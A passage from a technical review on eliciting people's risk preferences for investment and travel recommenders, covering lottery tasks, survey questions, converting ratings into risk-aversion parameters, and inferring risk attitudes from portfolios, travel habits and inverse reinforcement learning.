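In the investment task devised by Uri Gneezy and Jan Potters, a person divides a sum between cash and a risky project. Hackethal, Kirchler and colleagues (2020), in *On the (Ir)Relevance of Monetary Incentives in Risk Preference Elicitation Experiments*, offered investors €24 to divide between cash and a project that paid back 2.5 times the stake or nothing, with equal probability. Someone who invests x ends up with 24 − x or 24 + 1.5x. For a person with constant relative risk aversion γ, the best x satisfies γ = ln 1.5 / ln[(24 +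 1.5x)/(24 − x)]. Investing half implies a γ of about 0.32, and investing a quarter about 0.67. Anyone who is risk neutral or risk seeking should invest everything.

The formula makes these answers look more exact than they are. Garagnani (2023), in *The predictive power of risk elicitation tasks*, gave the task to two online samples of about 400 people from the general population. In the first sample 34% invested nothing, exactly half or everything, as did 38% in the second. Garagnani also set related allocation tasks in which any risk-averse person should have moved the slider all the way to one end. A large majority stopped in between, which suggests that many had not understood the task.

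A short series of choices, which economists call a staircase, can measure a person's certainty equivalent. Hackethal and colleagues began by offering a choice between a 50% chance of €45 and a sure €24. If the person took the gamble, the next sure amount was €36, and if she took the sure amount, it was €12. Each later change in the sure amount is half the previous one, so four answers locate her certainty equivalent within €3. For example, a person who refuses the gamble at €24, takes it at €12, refuses it at €18 and takes it at €15 has a certainty equivalent between €15 and €18, which corresponds to a γ between 0.24 and 0.37.

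Asking people to name a price for a gamble is quicker, but the wording affects the answer. Holt and Laury describe an experiment in which people set high selling prices for gambles they owned and low buying prices for gambles they didn't, which made them look risk seeking as sellers and cautious as buyers.

Hackethal and colleagues timed four of the formats:

| Format | Answers needed | What the developer gets | Average time |
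|---|---|---|---|
| Staircase | 4 | certainty equivalent within €3 | 0.9 minutes |
| Ordered menu | 1 | one of six ranges of γ | 1.1 minutes |
| Investment task | 1 | an amount, often a round number | 1.3 minutes |
| Ten-row price list | 10 | one of about nine ranges of γ | 2.6 minutes |

The extra time a price list takes doesn't necessarily lead to better predictions. Garagnani used each person's answers to predict their choices in 32 new pairs of gambles. Across the two samples, the price list predicted 67% to 69% of choices correctly and the investment task 67% to 70%. The menu, which only the second sample saw, predicted 61%, though its disadvantage depended on the utility function. Assuming that everyone was risk neutral, which requires no questions, gave 65%. Garagnani chose the 32 pairs to be informative about risk attitudes, which probably made them hard to predict, but an improvement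 of a few points over assuming risk neutrality is still small.

### When people choose inconsistently

People who face the same choice twice don't always answer the same way. The usual model of this is the logistic choice rule from the previous section, with V for an option's value and η for consistency. For two options it becomes

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−η[V(A) − V(B)]))

If the two values are equal, P(A) is 50%. As the gap between them widens, P(A) moves towards 0% or 100%. The rule therefore predicts that inconsistent answers will cluster around a person's switching row. Holt and Laury saw a similar pattern. Participants often began with the easy rows at the top and bottom, and were more likely to cross out and change answers near the switch.

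Holt and Laury used a similar rule that depends on the ratio of the two values instead of their difference. With their noise parameter at 0.1, a risk-neutral person takes the safe gamble 72% of the time in row 4, 28% in row 5 and 8% in row 6. A perfectly consistent risk-neutral person would go from 100% in row 4 to 0% in row 5.

The logistic rule has a flaw that affects estimates of γ. Apesteguia and Ballester's *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* shows that under standard models of this kind, a more risk-averse person can be less likely to choose the safer option. For example, multiplying every prize in row 6 of the price list by 20 makes the safe gamble pay $40 or $32 and the risky one $77 or $2. With η at 1, the probability of choosing the safe gamble rises from 61% when γ is 0.5 to 67% when γ is 1, then falls to 55% when γ is 2 and 51% when γ is 3. The utility function flattens as γ rises,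 so the gap between the two gambles' utilities shrinks almost to nothing, and the rule gives a probability close to 50% when the gap is small.

A developer who saw a user take the safe gamble 55% of the time could not tell whether the user's γ was 0.44 or 2. One fix is to apply the rule to certainty equivalents, which are always measured in dollars. If one option is a sure sum, the gamble's certainty equivalent falls steadily as γ rises, so the probability of taking the sure sum rises.

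The clearest sign of noise in a price list is a person switching to the risky gamble and then back again. Only 28 of Holt and Laury's 212 participants, all students or business school staff, did so in the first list. Hackethal and colleagues found inconsistent switching among 7% of students and professional investors and 23% of a bank's private clients. In Garagnani's general-population samples, the figures were 32% and 28%. Users of a travel or investment app probably resemble the bank's clients more than they resemble students. A slider that allows only one switching point makes the data consistent without making users any less confused.

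### How random answers can look like a risk attitude

Suppose a person doesn't understand Holt and Laury's list and flips a coin for every row. On average she makes five safe choices, one more than a risk-neutral person would, and the table classifies that number as slightly risk averse.

The bias depends on how the designer built the list. In *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences*, Mechera‑Ostrovsky, Heinke and colleagues (2022) give the example of a 20-row list in which the gamble is always a 50% chance of $300 and the sure amount rises from $0 to $190. A risk-neutral person takes the gamble in the first 15 rows and is indifferent in the 16th. Someone who flips a coin in every row takes it in about ten, so she looks markedly risk averse. If the sure amounts ran from $100 to $290 instead, a risk-neutral person would take the gamble in only five rows, and the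 coin-flipper would look risk seeking.

Errors that look like risk attitudes have confused research on whether intelligence affects risk-taking. Some experimenters had reported that people with higher cognitive ability were less risk averse, and others had reported the opposite. Mechera‑Ostrovsky and colleagues combined 62 correlations from 30 studies with 18,422 participants. The overall correlation between ability and risk aversion was close to zero, at −0.03 with a 95% credible interval from −0.08 to 0.02. The average correlation was −0.10 in tasks where random answers would look cautious, 0.01 in tasks where they would look risk seeking, and 0.02 in balanced tasks. People with lower scores seem to make more errors, which can look like caution or risk seeking depending on the task's design.

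A comparison across studies can't prove this, because the studies differed in other ways. Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2016) tested it experimentally in *Risk Aversion Relates to Cognitive Ability*. They gave a large sample of Danes choice tasks that varied the bias from random choices, and produced both positive and negative correlations between cognitive ability and risk aversion. In a working paper from the same project, Andersson, Tyran and colleagues (2013) allowed the amount of noise to differ between people, and the correlation was no longer significant.

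A recommender could give a client a cautious portfolio she never asked for because the questions confused her. Balancing the list so that a risk-neutral person switches in the middle only partly helps, because errors pull every answer towards the middle, making very cautious clients look bolder than they are and bold clients look more cautious. It is safer to estimate each user's noise along with her γ and to include a few questions with an obviously better answer, like row 10. Garagnani put four such questions among the 36 pairs, and 18% of the first sample and 11% of the second got at least one wrong.

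Adding rows to a list is another way to get a more precise answer. Caferra and colleagues tested how stable answers to longer lists are with 97 economics students in Bari. Each student answered two of four formats (a ten-row list, a 20-row list and two menus), practised each with dice for 24 unpaid rounds, and answered again. After practice, 26 of 39 students changed their answer on the 20-row list, compared with 15 of 42 on the ten-row list and about half on the menus.

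A 20-row list has finer steps, so a small change of mind is more likely to show up as a different row. More frequent row changes on a long list therefore aren't necessarily evidence against using one. The average answer did not shift significantly on either list. The lists preserved the ranking of students from bold to cautious better than the menus did, with correlations between the two answers of 0.69 and 0.73 for the lists and 0.34 and 0.37 for the menus.

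More worryingly, students who made more mistakes recording their dice rolls and payoffs on the lists tended to give more cautious final answers. The menus showed no such pattern. The experiment had no group that answered twice without practising, so it can't separate the effect of practice from the effect of being asked again.

### Real and imaginary money

Few apps will pay their users to answer questions about gambles, so almost all of their questions will be hypothetical. Holt and Laury tested whether this matters by multiplying the prizes by 20, 50 and 90 and asking people to choose both for imaginary money and for cash. With the original small prizes, paid in cash, participants made 5.2 safe choices on average. As the prizes grew, the average stayed close to that for imaginary money (4.9, 5.1 and 5.3) but rose for cash (6.0, 6.8 and 7.2). At the highest stakes the risky gamble paid $346.50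 or $9, and 6 of the 18 participants chose it only when the $346.50 was certain.

Participants had always made the cash choices after the imaginary ones, so the order of the tasks might have made them more cautious. In a 2005 follow-up, Holt and Laury gave new participants only one list each. Multiplying the prizes by 20 raised the average number of safe choices from 5.7 to 6.7 with cash, and from 5.6 to 5.7 with imaginary money. The order of the tasks therefore cannot explain the effect.

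Hackethal and colleagues seem to contradict this. They randomly assigned 1,727 private investors, professional investors and students to receive either a flat fee or a fee plus the winnings from one of their choices. They compared the two kinds of payment on four tasks in each of the three groups, and found no significant difference in 10 of the 12 comparisons. In the other two, students and professional investors were more cautious with real money on Holt and Laury's list, by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

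The difference in stakes explains much of the disagreement between the two results. Hackethal and colleagues offered prizes of at most about €60 to investors and €15 to students, and they make no claim about high stakes. Holt and Laury also found almost no difference between real and imaginary money when the prizes were under $4, but a clear one when they reached $77. Hackethal and colleagues could also have missed small effects, especially among the 251 professionals.

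Clatterbuck and colleagues treat Holt and Laury's results as a reason not to rely on hypothetical gambles at all, but the evidence on incentives doesn't support going that far. Imaginary money seems to be an acceptable substitute for real money when the sums are small. When the sums are large, people underestimate how cautious they will be, so an adviser who asks a client about imaginary losses of thousands of dollars should treat her answer as the most risk she is likely to accept.

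Applying a small-stakes answer to a large decision causes the same error. Holt and Laury fitted a formula to their cash results in which relative risk aversion rises with the prize, from about 0.3 at $2 to 0.6 at $40 and 1.2 at $180. By that formula, a γ measured with small sums would understate a user's risk aversion in a decision about her savings.

A travel assistant can avoid imaginary stakes by asking about a trip the user is about to book. If it offers her a predictable itinerary and a variable one for next Tuesday, she will take the trip she chooses. But real itineraries also differ in price, airline and departure time, so the assistant can't control the options as it could in the ten rows, and her choice is harder to interpret.

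## Asking people how willing they are to take risks

A developer can also ask users directly how much risk they like to take, without using gambles. The question takes seconds, requires no arithmetic, and works for both career moves and flights. Many economists distrust the answers because nobody pays people to answer carefully or honestly, and Mata, Frey and colleagues (2018), in *Risk Preference*, note that critics dismiss them as "cheap talk". Still, people's answers match much of what they do in life. But the answers are numbers on a scale with no units, which makes them hard for a recommender to use.

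### The questions

The best-known version is the general risk question. People tick a box from 0 ("not at all willing to take risks") to 10 ("very willing to take risks") to say whether they are generally prepared to take risks or try to avoid them. The domain versions use the same scale for a specific setting: driving, financial matters, sport and leisure, career or health.

The Domain-Specific Risk-Taking scale, or DOSPERT, asks people to rate from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to do particular acts. Blais and Weber (2006), in *A Domain-Specific Risk-Taking (DOSPERT) scale for adult populations*, cut an earlier list of 40 acts to 30, six for each of five domains (ethical, financial, health and safety, recreational, and social). The acts include "Taking a weekend sky-diving class" and "Investing 10% of your annual income in a new business venture". Someone who answers 2, 3, 1, 4, 5 and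 3 to the financial items scores 18 out of 42, a little below the average of 19.6 among Blais and Weber's 359 participants.

In a second pass, people rate how risky each act seems to them. This distinguishes a skydiver who thinks the sport is safe from one who enjoys danger. On average, the stated likelihood of taking part fell by 0.87 points for each extra point of perceived risk. *Scoring Instructions for the DOSPERT Scale* (Frey, Duncan and Weber, 2020) describes a newer method that needs only the first pass. This halves the number of answers but can't distinguish the two skydivers.

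Questions about past behaviour are more concrete than questions about willingness to take risks. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that a travel assistant could ask how early the user usually gets to the airport, how often she misses flights, and how early she arrived for each of her last ten departures from the same airport. Other researchers have asked about traffic offences and smoking.

Investment firms typically ask several multiple-choice questions and add up the points. A hypothetical questionnaire might ask a client five questions, each worth 1 to 5 points, about how soon she needs the money, how secure her income is, how much investing she has done, what she would do if her portfolio fell by 20%, and whether she prefers steady or fast growth. A total of 5 to 11 could count as cautious, 12 to 18 as balanced, and 19 to 25 as adventurous.

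### The German study

The main evidence for the general risk question comes from *Individual risk attitudes* (Dohmen, Falk and colleagues, 2009), which used the 2004 wave of a long-running, representative survey of adults in Germany. The wave covered 22,019 people in 11,803 households, and only 72 people skipped the general question. The most common answer was 5 and the average was 4.4. About 7% ticked 0, and fewer ticked 10.

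Women rated themselves about 0.6 points lower than men of the same age and height, and ratings were about a third of a point lower for every ten years of age. Taller people and people with highly educated parents rated themselves more willing to take risks. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite an earlier version of the study for the opposite claim about height and parents' education, so a developer who set defaults from their summary would adjust for both in the wrong direction.

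To check the answers against behaviour, Dohmen and colleagues interviewed another 450 people at home. Participants answered the general question and then, more than 20 minutes and 85 questions later, completed a 20-row price list. Each row offered a choice between a 50% chance of €300 and a sure amount, which rose by €10 from row to row. One participant in seven received the outcome of one of their choices. About 78% came out as risk averse, but random answers may have inflated that figure. Mechera‑Ostrovsky and colleagues used the same list to show how random answers can look cautious.

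People who rated themselves more willing to take risks held out for larger sure amounts. The reported coefficient is 0.611 per point on the scale, which fits the list only if the unit is a €10 step, so each extra point went with about €6 more. The link remained after controlling for age, sex, income, education and health, but shrank to about €4 per point. It is statistically solid but predicts individual choices poorly. People's amounts typically differed from the prediction by about €65, while moving from 0 to 10 on the scale shifts the prediction by only €61. The figures imply a correlation of roughly 0.23.

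The answers were better at predicting behaviour outside the experiment. The table shows how much more likely a behaviour was, in percentage points, among people whose answer was one standard deviation higher (about two and a half points on the scale). The comparisons hold age, sex, height, parents' education, income and wealth constant.

| Behaviour | Share of people | General question | Question about that domain |
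|---|---|---|---|
| Household owns shares | 34% | +2.9 | +11.7 (financial matters) |
| Plays sport at least monthly | 66% | +6.1 | +14.3 (sport and leisure) |
| Self-employed | 8% | +2.4 | +3.6 (career) |
| Smokes | 29% | +3.7 | +6.0 (health) |

The general question predicted all four behaviours, but the matching domain question predicted each one better, and for shares it was four times as strong. An investment adviser should therefore ask about financial risk. The table also gives reason not to treat one habit as a sign of all the others. Smokers were no more willing than other people to take risks with money, so a robo-adviser would learn little by asking clients whether they smoke.

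Answers for any two domains correlated at about 0.5. Dohmen and colleagues also ran a principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the six answers that captures as much of their variation as possible. This sum captured about 60% of the variation, which they interpreted as a sign of a single underlying trait. The 60% adds little evidence beyond the correlations, because six answers that all correlate at 0.5 would give a first component that captures (1 + 5 × 0.5)/6, or 58%, of the variation. Some of the correlation may also come from answering habits, since a person who ticks high numbers on every scale will look willing to take risks in every domain.

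Blais and Weber seem to report the reverse, that a person's scores varied about seven times as much from one domain to another as average scores varied from person to person. But their published averages and variances suggest that about half the variation within people comes from differences between domains that nearly everyone shares. For example, most people would sooner disagree with a boss than commit an ethical breach, and the average social score was 32.6, against 16.9 for the ethical one. By the same estimate, the ratio falls to about two to one without these shared differences. A general question would still miss much of how a person's answers vary by domain, and answers can differ even between domains with similar names. *DOSPERT+M*, a survey of 344 Americans, found that answers about medical risks correlated poorly with the standard health and safety items. Likewise, the recreational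 items may not show a travel assistant how willing someone is to risk a missed connection.

People in the German study reported their own behaviour, so someone who liked to seem daring could have exaggerated both their willingness to take risks and the risks they took. *The Convergent and External Validity of Risk Preference Elicitation Methods* (Bokern, Linde and colleagues, 2023) avoids most of this problem by linking the answers of 4,282 Dutch workers to official records of their savings, investments, debt and self-employment. The researchers also asked whether people followed COVID-19 advice. Each self-rating question was related to at least six of the seven behaviours, while no paid task was related to more than three. After a correction for measurement error, people who scored one standard deviation higher on the financial question were 11 percentage points more likely to have investments,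 close to the German figure.

### What people have in mind

A vague question may work well because people answer it from experience. In *How people know their risk preference* (2020), Arslan, Brümmer and colleagues asked 3,493 Germans the general question and then asked what they had been thinking about when they answered. Investments, relationships, traffic and careers came up most. People mostly recalled risks they had chosen and could control, and 68% of those asked about the past year's risks said taking them had been worthwhile. People also know whether they changed jobs by choice or because they had to, which an outsider can't tell from the job change alone.

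People who answer from memory also recall some risks more readily than others. More than half of those who named a risk clearly described one they had taken, and only 2% described one they had avoided. Participants mentioned surgery 116 times and smoking seven times. Younger people more often recalled risks in careers and sport, while older people more often recalled risks in traffic, health and safety, so a 6 from a student and a 6 from a pensioner may reflect different kinds of risk. If shareholders rate themselves as bold because they remember buying shares, the rating partly reflects past behaviour, which an investment app may already have on file.

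Expectations also affect the answer. Dohmen, Quercia and Willrodt (2018), in *Willingness to Take Risk*, asked 348 participants, nearly all students, whether they had thought of the good or bad sides of risk while answering the general question. Each step towards the good side on a seven-point scale went with a self-rating almost one point higher. This focus, sex and a reasoning test together explained 41% of the variation in answers, compared with 3% for sex and the test alone. Optimists were more likely to think of the good sides. Participants described their thoughts only after rating themselves, so some may have changed the description to fit the rating.

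If the question measures optimism as well as caution, it should predict behaviour better, because both affect what people do. But a recommender that estimates the odds itself may mistake pessimism for risk aversion. Suppose Kate rates her willingness to take risks as 3 because she expects flights to go wrong. If the assistant knows that a connection succeeds 95% of the time but treats her 3 as pure risk aversion, it will add a larger safety margin than she would want if she knew the odds.

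### Other distortions

People who want to look good may understate their risk-taking. In the research behind the original DOSPERT, the more people tended to present themselves favourably, the less ethical risk (a correlation of −0.51) and health risk (−0.34) they reported, though some of them may really have taken fewer of these risks. Blais and Weber report no such link for financial or recreational risk, which suggests that the problem is smaller for an investment or travel app than for one that gives medical advice.

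The same number can also mean different things to different people. Batista and Umblijs (2014), in *Migration, Risk Attitudes, and Entrepreneurship*, addressed this with anchoring vignettes, short descriptions of invented people whom respondents rate on the same scale as themselves. Suppose two travellers both rate themselves 5 out of 7, then rate three invented travellers, from one who always books long layovers to one who books 40-minute connections. The first respondent rates the three 2, 4 and 6, and the second rates them 1, 2 and 4. On the adjusted scale, 1 means below the most cautious invented traveller, 2 means equal to that traveller, 3 means between that traveller and the next, and so on up to 7, which means above the boldest. The first respondent's 5 stays a 5, and the second's becomes a 7.

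Among immigrants in Dublin, willingness to take risks was significantly linked to self-employment in the adjusted ratings but not in the unadjusted ones. The method assumes that people rate themselves and the invented characters by the same standard. It fails for anyone who gives all three characters the same rating, because their own position among the characters is then ambiguous.

Questionnaires that add up points can mix willingness with capacity. On the invented form above, a retired trader who needs her money soon, has no secure income and loves risk might score 1, 1, 5, 5 and 5. A nervous 30-year-old with a safe job and decades to invest might score 5, 5, 3, 2 and 2. Both total 17 and count as balanced, although the trader can't afford the losses and the 30-year-old doesn't want them. Separate scores for willingness and capacity would show the adviser which problem each client has.

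Answers may also change with the market. After a crash, a client probably has losses on her mind, and the students who thought of large losses rated themselves less willing to take risks. Her rating might drop because she is gloomier about share prices or has less money, even if her attitude to risk is the same. Mata and colleagues find that self-ratings are more stable over the years than choices between gambles, but they point out that people's ranking can stay the same while everyone's rating shifts. If every client's rating dropped one point after a crash, the ranking would not change, but a firm with fixed cut-offs would move some clients into safer portfolios and sell their shares at low prices.

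### Whether a machine gets better answers

Some of these distortions might shrink if software asked the questions. People may care less about impressing a chatbot, but Clatterbuck and colleagues say this is unclear. The review they cite is from 1999 and covers computerised questionnaires rather than conversational software. Batista and Umblijs cite research showing that an interviewer's sex and nationality affect survey answers. Software can remove that influence, though a chatbot with a name and a voice might bring some of it back.

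A chatbot could also ask what the user had in mind when choosing a rating. In the study by Arslan and colleagues, readers guessed a person's self-rating from only her short explanation. Their guesses had a correlation of 0.27 with the actual ratings and were more accurate when they felt confident. The explanations are therefore somewhat informative, but not enough to replace the rating. They might be more useful for spotting a rating of 3 that reflects a fear of flying or a recent loss. An app that can look up past bookings has less need to ask users to remember them. Vignettes, separate questions about risk capacity, and repeat questions in calmer markets would help with the remaining problems, but a paper form can include those too.

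### Turning a 7 into a parameter

Crosetto (2025), in course slides on measuring risk attitudes, warns that questionnaire results are "not suitable to be plugged into models". A rating of 7 out of 10 can't be used directly as the risk-aversion parameter γ, because the question doesn't specify payoffs and the step from 2 to 3 may not be as large as the step from 7 to 8. Developers who need a value for γ can get one in several ways, but the results can differ widely.

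The simplest way to use the answer is to sort it into bands. A firm might call 0 to 3 cautious, 4 to 6 balanced and 7 to 10 adventurous, and give each band a portfolio or a γ. This treats a 7 the same as a 10 but differently from a 6, and the developer has to choose each γ by judgement. The cut-offs also have to suit the question, because in the German survey a 7 was about one standard deviation above average on the general question and about two above on the financial one.

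A regression fitted to people who have answered both the scale and a set of gambles can predict choices from scale answers. With the figures from the German experiment, an answer of 7 predicts a sure amount of 5.92 + 0.611 × 7 = 10.2 steps of €10, or about €102, for the 50% chance of €300. Under constant relative risk aversion with wealth left out, this corresponds to a γ of 0.36. About two-thirds of the people who answer 7 would have a γ between −0.18, which is risk seeking, and 0.67. The predictions for answers of 0 and 10 are 0.57 and 0.24, so γ varies more among people who give the same answer than the average does between the two ends of the scale.

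The choice of gamble matters as much. Dohmen and colleagues also asked people to imagine winning €100,000 and choose how much to put into an asset that was equally likely to double or halve. From the answers and people's wealth, they derived a rule for estimating γ from a person's rating on the scale. For someone with no other wealth, γ is about 2.9 minus 0.381 for each point. A rating of 7 gives a γ of 0.23, close to the 0.36 from the paid list, but a rating of 2 gives 2.1, compared with 0.52 from the paid list. A person with a γ of 2.1 should put about €23,000 of the €100,000 into the asset, while a person with a γ of 0.52 should put in about €97,000.

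The last approach is to match answers to portfolios without estimating γ at all. A firm can look up which portfolios earlier clients with the same answer chose and offer the new client the same, which assumes that those clients chose well and had similar finances. Suppose the clients who ticked 7 mostly held the aggressive one of Charles Schwab's three model portfolios. A developer can work back from that to a range for γ. If returns are roughly lognormal, a person with constant relative risk aversion prefers the portfolio with the highest value of

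growth rate − (γ − 1)/2 × variance

The conservative, moderate and aggressive portfolios returned 8.1%, 9.4% and 10.0% a year, with standard deviations of 9.1%, 15.6% and 20.5%. On those figures, the aggressive portfolio is best for someone whose γ is below about 1.6, and the conservative one for someone whose γ is above about 2.5. Matching an answer of 7 to the aggressive portfolio therefore implies only that the person's γ is below about 1.6, and only if future returns resemble past ones.

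The same thresholds turn the other estimates into recommendations:

| Method | Answer of 7 | Answer of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bands | adventurous: aggressive portfolio | cautious: conservative portfolio |
| Regression on paid choices, €300 | γ = 0.36: aggressive portfolio | γ = 0.52: aggressive portfolio |
| Regression on imagined choices, €100,000 | γ = 0.23: aggressive portfolio | γ = 2.1: moderate portfolio |

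All three methods lead to the same portfolio for a person who ticked 7, but to three different ones for a person who ticked 2. The regression on paid choices would put even a person who ticked 0 into the aggressive portfolio, because it applies a γ measured on €300, with wealth left out, to her savings. Holt and Laury found that people grow more cautious as the stakes rise, which is a reason to distrust the regression here. A firm can test any of these conversions by telling the client that the portfolio's worst loss, 44.4%, would have shrunk €10,000 to €5,560. If a client who ticked 7 says she would have sold at that point, the firm should offer her a safer portfolio.

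## Inferring risk attitudes from past behaviour

Many users have already made the kind of decision a recommender is meant to advise on. An investment app has a record of their holdings, an airline has their bookings, and a phone may have recorded when they reached the airport. Using these records takes none of the user's time, and the choices had real consequences, unlike answers to hypothetical gambles or rating scales. But past choices don't come with the odds, payoffs and alternatives stated, as they are in a questionnaire. The developer has to fill these in, and the inferred risk attitude can change a great deal depending on how they do it.

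### What a portfolio implies

Suppose a client keeps 60% of her savings in shares and the rest in a safe account. Shares return more on average, and economists call the difference the equity premium. If she has mean-variance preferences over percentage returns, putting a fraction w of her savings in shares is worth w × premium − (γ/2) × w² × variance to her. Raising w a little adds the premium and costs γ × w × variance, so the best w is where the two are equal:

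w = equity premium / (γ × variance)

A person with constant relative risk aversion who can keep rebalancing follows much the same rule. Solving it for γ gives γ = premium / (w × variance). With a premium of 5% a year and a volatility (standard deviation) of 16%, the variance is 0.0256, and a 60% holding implies a γ of about 3.3.

That calculation uses the developer's forecast, but the client chose her portfolio using her own. The same 60% is consistent with very different people:

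| What lies behind the 60% holding | Implied γ |
|---|---|
| She expects a 5% premium and 16% volatility | 3.3 |
| She expects a 2% premium and 16% volatility | 1.3 |
| She expects a 5% premium and 25% volatility | 1.3 |
| She expects a 5% premium and 16% volatility, and has twice as much again in a savings account elsewhere | 9.8 |

The last row differs because shares make up only 20% of everything she owns. An app that sees only one of several accounts can therefore mistake a cautious saver for a bold one.

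An adviser cannot separate her beliefs about returns from her attitude to risk by looking at the holding alone, and the difference matters when the adviser acts on its own forecast. If her γ is 3.3, the adviser should leave her at 60%. If her γ is 1.3 and she held 60% because she was pessimistic about returns, the formula gives 150%, which means putting everything in shares if she cannot borrow. Asking what return she expects helps, but the estimate of γ is only as precise as her answer. If she says "somewhere between 1% and 3%", her γ could be anything from 0.65 to 1.95.

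Alsabah, Capponi and colleagues (2019), in *Robo-advising*, model an adviser that learns by watching a client choose from a set of ready-made portfolios. They assume that each portfolio is the best one for a single level of risk aversion, so the adviser can infer the client's level from her choice. They also assume that stress or a passing mood may distort any one choice but that her choices reflect her true attitude on average, so the adviser has to see several before it can rely on its estimate.

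However, this model assumes that the adviser knows how returns behave in each state of the market and that the client chooses as if she knew it too. It also lets risk aversion change with the market, because investors tend to take more risk after shares have done well. But an investor who buys after a rise may only have become more optimistic, and the model would treat that as a fall in risk aversion.

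### What an early arrival at the airport implies

Suppose a traveller always reaches the airport two hours earlier than she would need to if nothing went wrong, and this cuts her chance of missing the flight by five percentage points, from 6% to 1%. If she is risk neutral, the early start is worthwhile only when missing the flight is at least as bad for her as 40 hours of waiting (2 / 0.05).

If allowing a third hour would cut her chance of missing the flight from 1% to 0.5% and she doesn't allow it, then missing a flight is less bad for her than losing 200 hours. So if she knows the odds, her habit implies that missing a flight is as bad for her as losing somewhere between 40 and 200 hours. If she believes the first two hours cut the risk by 15 points instead of 5, the lower limit falls to about 13 hours.

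This calculation assumed she was risk-neutral, so it hasn't measured her attitude to risk. To estimate her caution, the app needs to learn from some other source how bad a missed flight is for her. Suppose the next flight leaves a day later, so missing hers means a 24-hour delay. Arriving early then saves her only 1.2 hours of delay on average (24 × 0.05) but takes two hours of her time, so a risk-neutral traveller shouldn't do it.

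Mild caution is enough to explain her early start. If she weighs lost hours using constant absolute risk aversion, which gives larger losses disproportionate weight, the early start is worthwhile once her coefficient a reaches about 0.044 per hour. At that value, she would find a certain delay of five and a half hours about as bad as a coin toss between no delay and ten hours. But the habit would make just as much sense for a risk-neutral traveller who thinks the two hours reduce the risk by at least 8.3 percentage points, or for one who is flying to a wedding and would lose far more than a day.

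Clatterbuck and colleagues concentrate on the wish to avoid the worst outcome, partly because it is hard to tell how people weight probabilities from simple errors about them. Unlike an economist with old records, a travel assistant can test for such errors by showing the traveller the 6% and the 1% and seeing whether she starts to leave home later. If she does, much of what looked like caution was a mistaken belief. If she doesn't, that suggests the reason is her attitude to risk or how bad it would be for her to miss the flight.

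### Choosing between roads

Transport economists apply the same reasoning to drivers who can pay to avoid an unreliable road. For example, a toll lane might cost $4 and run beside a free lane that is often congested. In the usual model, a driver values each minute of average travel time saved at t and each minute of standard deviation removed at s. If she pays on a day when the toll lane saves 10 minutes on average and cuts the standard deviation by 10 minutes, then 10t + 10s is at least $4. If she stays on the free road on a day when the average saving is the same but the standard deviation falls by only 2 minutes, then 10t + 2s is at most $4. If t is 30 cents, s is therefore between 10 and 50 cents.

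A long record of trips would narrow that range, as long as average delay and unreliability do not always rise together. On most roads they largely do, because congestion causes both. When they do, the record shows how much she will pay in total to avoid congestion, but not how much of that is for reliability.

The price s also reflects more than a dislike of risk. Suppose a commuter who must be at work by nine can take either a road that always takes 30 minutes or one that takes 20 or 40 with equal probability. The average trip is the same length, but she has to leave at 8:20 instead of 8:30 if she takes the variable road. She will pay to avoid it even if she is risk neutral about travel time, because her start time is fixed. An assistant that interpreted her toll payments as risk aversion would offer her slow, predictable routes on a Sunday afternoon, when she has no deadline.

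### Inverse optimisation

The examples so far used one or two choices, but inverse optimisation can use a whole record of them. It takes an investor's portfolio and calculates the preferences that would make it the best one, reversing ordinary optimisation, which calculates the best portfolio from known preferences.

*Inverse Optimization* (2021), a survey of the field, describes the standard method for inferring an investor's risk tolerance from a series of past portfolios. For each portfolio, the method takes the mean returns of the available assets, the covariances between them (how far they move together), and the constraints the investor faced. It uses the equations that hold at the best mean-variance portfolio and finds the single risk-tolerance value that comes closest to satisfying them, since real portfolios rarely satisfy them exactly.

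Suppose a client holds 60% in shares and the rest in a safe account for three years. The forecast premium on shares is 5% in the first year, 4% in the second and 6% in the third, and volatility is 16% throughout. Fitting each year separately gives γ values of 3.3, 2.6 and 3.9. The single value that minimises the sum of squared gaps between predicted and actual holdings is 3.3, for which the formula predicts share holdings of 58%, 47% and 70%.

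But the client never changed her allocation. She may have set up automatic rebalancing and stopped reading the emails, in which case the three values reflect the forecasts rather than her attitude to risk. Any method that estimates a changing attitude faces this problem. *Learning Risk Preferences from Investment Portfolios Using Inverse Optimization* (2020) was, to its authors' knowledge, the first to recover time-varying mean-variance preferences this way, using mutual fund portfolios and asset prices. Fund managers trade for a living, so a change in their holdings is more likely to be deliberate than a change, or the lack of one, in a saver's account. But the result describes how a manager runs a fund, and the fund's investors may have quite different attitudes to risk.

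*Inverse Portfolio Optimization with Synthetic Investor Data* (2025) reports that financial applications of this research are still sparse compared with those in other fields, that most assume fixed preferences, and that few allow for market shocks or offer rigorous statistical guarantees.

### Risk-sensitive inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning suits decisions such as driving or when to book a trip, where each choice changes the options that follow. Many different goals can explain the same behaviour, a basic weakness that *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) traces back to the 2000 paper in which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formally introduced inverse reinforcement learning. Most work since then has also assumed that the person is risk neutral. An algorithm with that assumption has to attribute every cautious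 act to taste, so it would infer that Kate, who booked the mediocre restaurant to be sure of a table, must like the food there.

*Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (Singh, Lacotte and colleagues, 2017) extends a method that Anirudha Majumdar and others published earlier that year. It infers a person's cost function, which measures how bad each outcome is for her, and a set of probability distributions. The model assumes that she judges each action by its expected cost under the worst distribution in the set. She is risk neutral if the set contains only the true distribution, and considers only the worst case if it contains every possible distribution. Conditional value-at-risk and spectral risk measures are special cases of this model.

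In a simplified example, a driver who follows another car closely has a loss of 0 if that car keeps going and 10 if it brakes. If she hangs back, her loss is always 4. The car ahead brakes 30% of the time. A risk-neutral driver follows closely because her expected loss is 3. A driver whose set of braking probabilities runs from 20% to 50% uses the 50%, gets an expected loss of 5, and hangs back. An observer who sees a driver follow closely can infer that her set contains no probability above 40%. In the single-decision version of the method, the algorithm starts with every distribution and removes those that each observed choice rules out. With a simulated decision-maker who never made mistakes, predictions became accurate after about ten choices.

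The test with people used a driving simulator, in which ten participants followed a car as closely as they could without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds the car ahead randomly carried on, sped up, braked or changed lanes. The algorithm took one minute of each participant's driving, the list of four manoeuvres and six hand-picked features of cost, such as the gap between the cars and the jerkiness of the ride. It then looked for the feature weights and manoeuvre probabilities that made the observed driving most probable, assuming that people usually but not always choose the lower-cost action.

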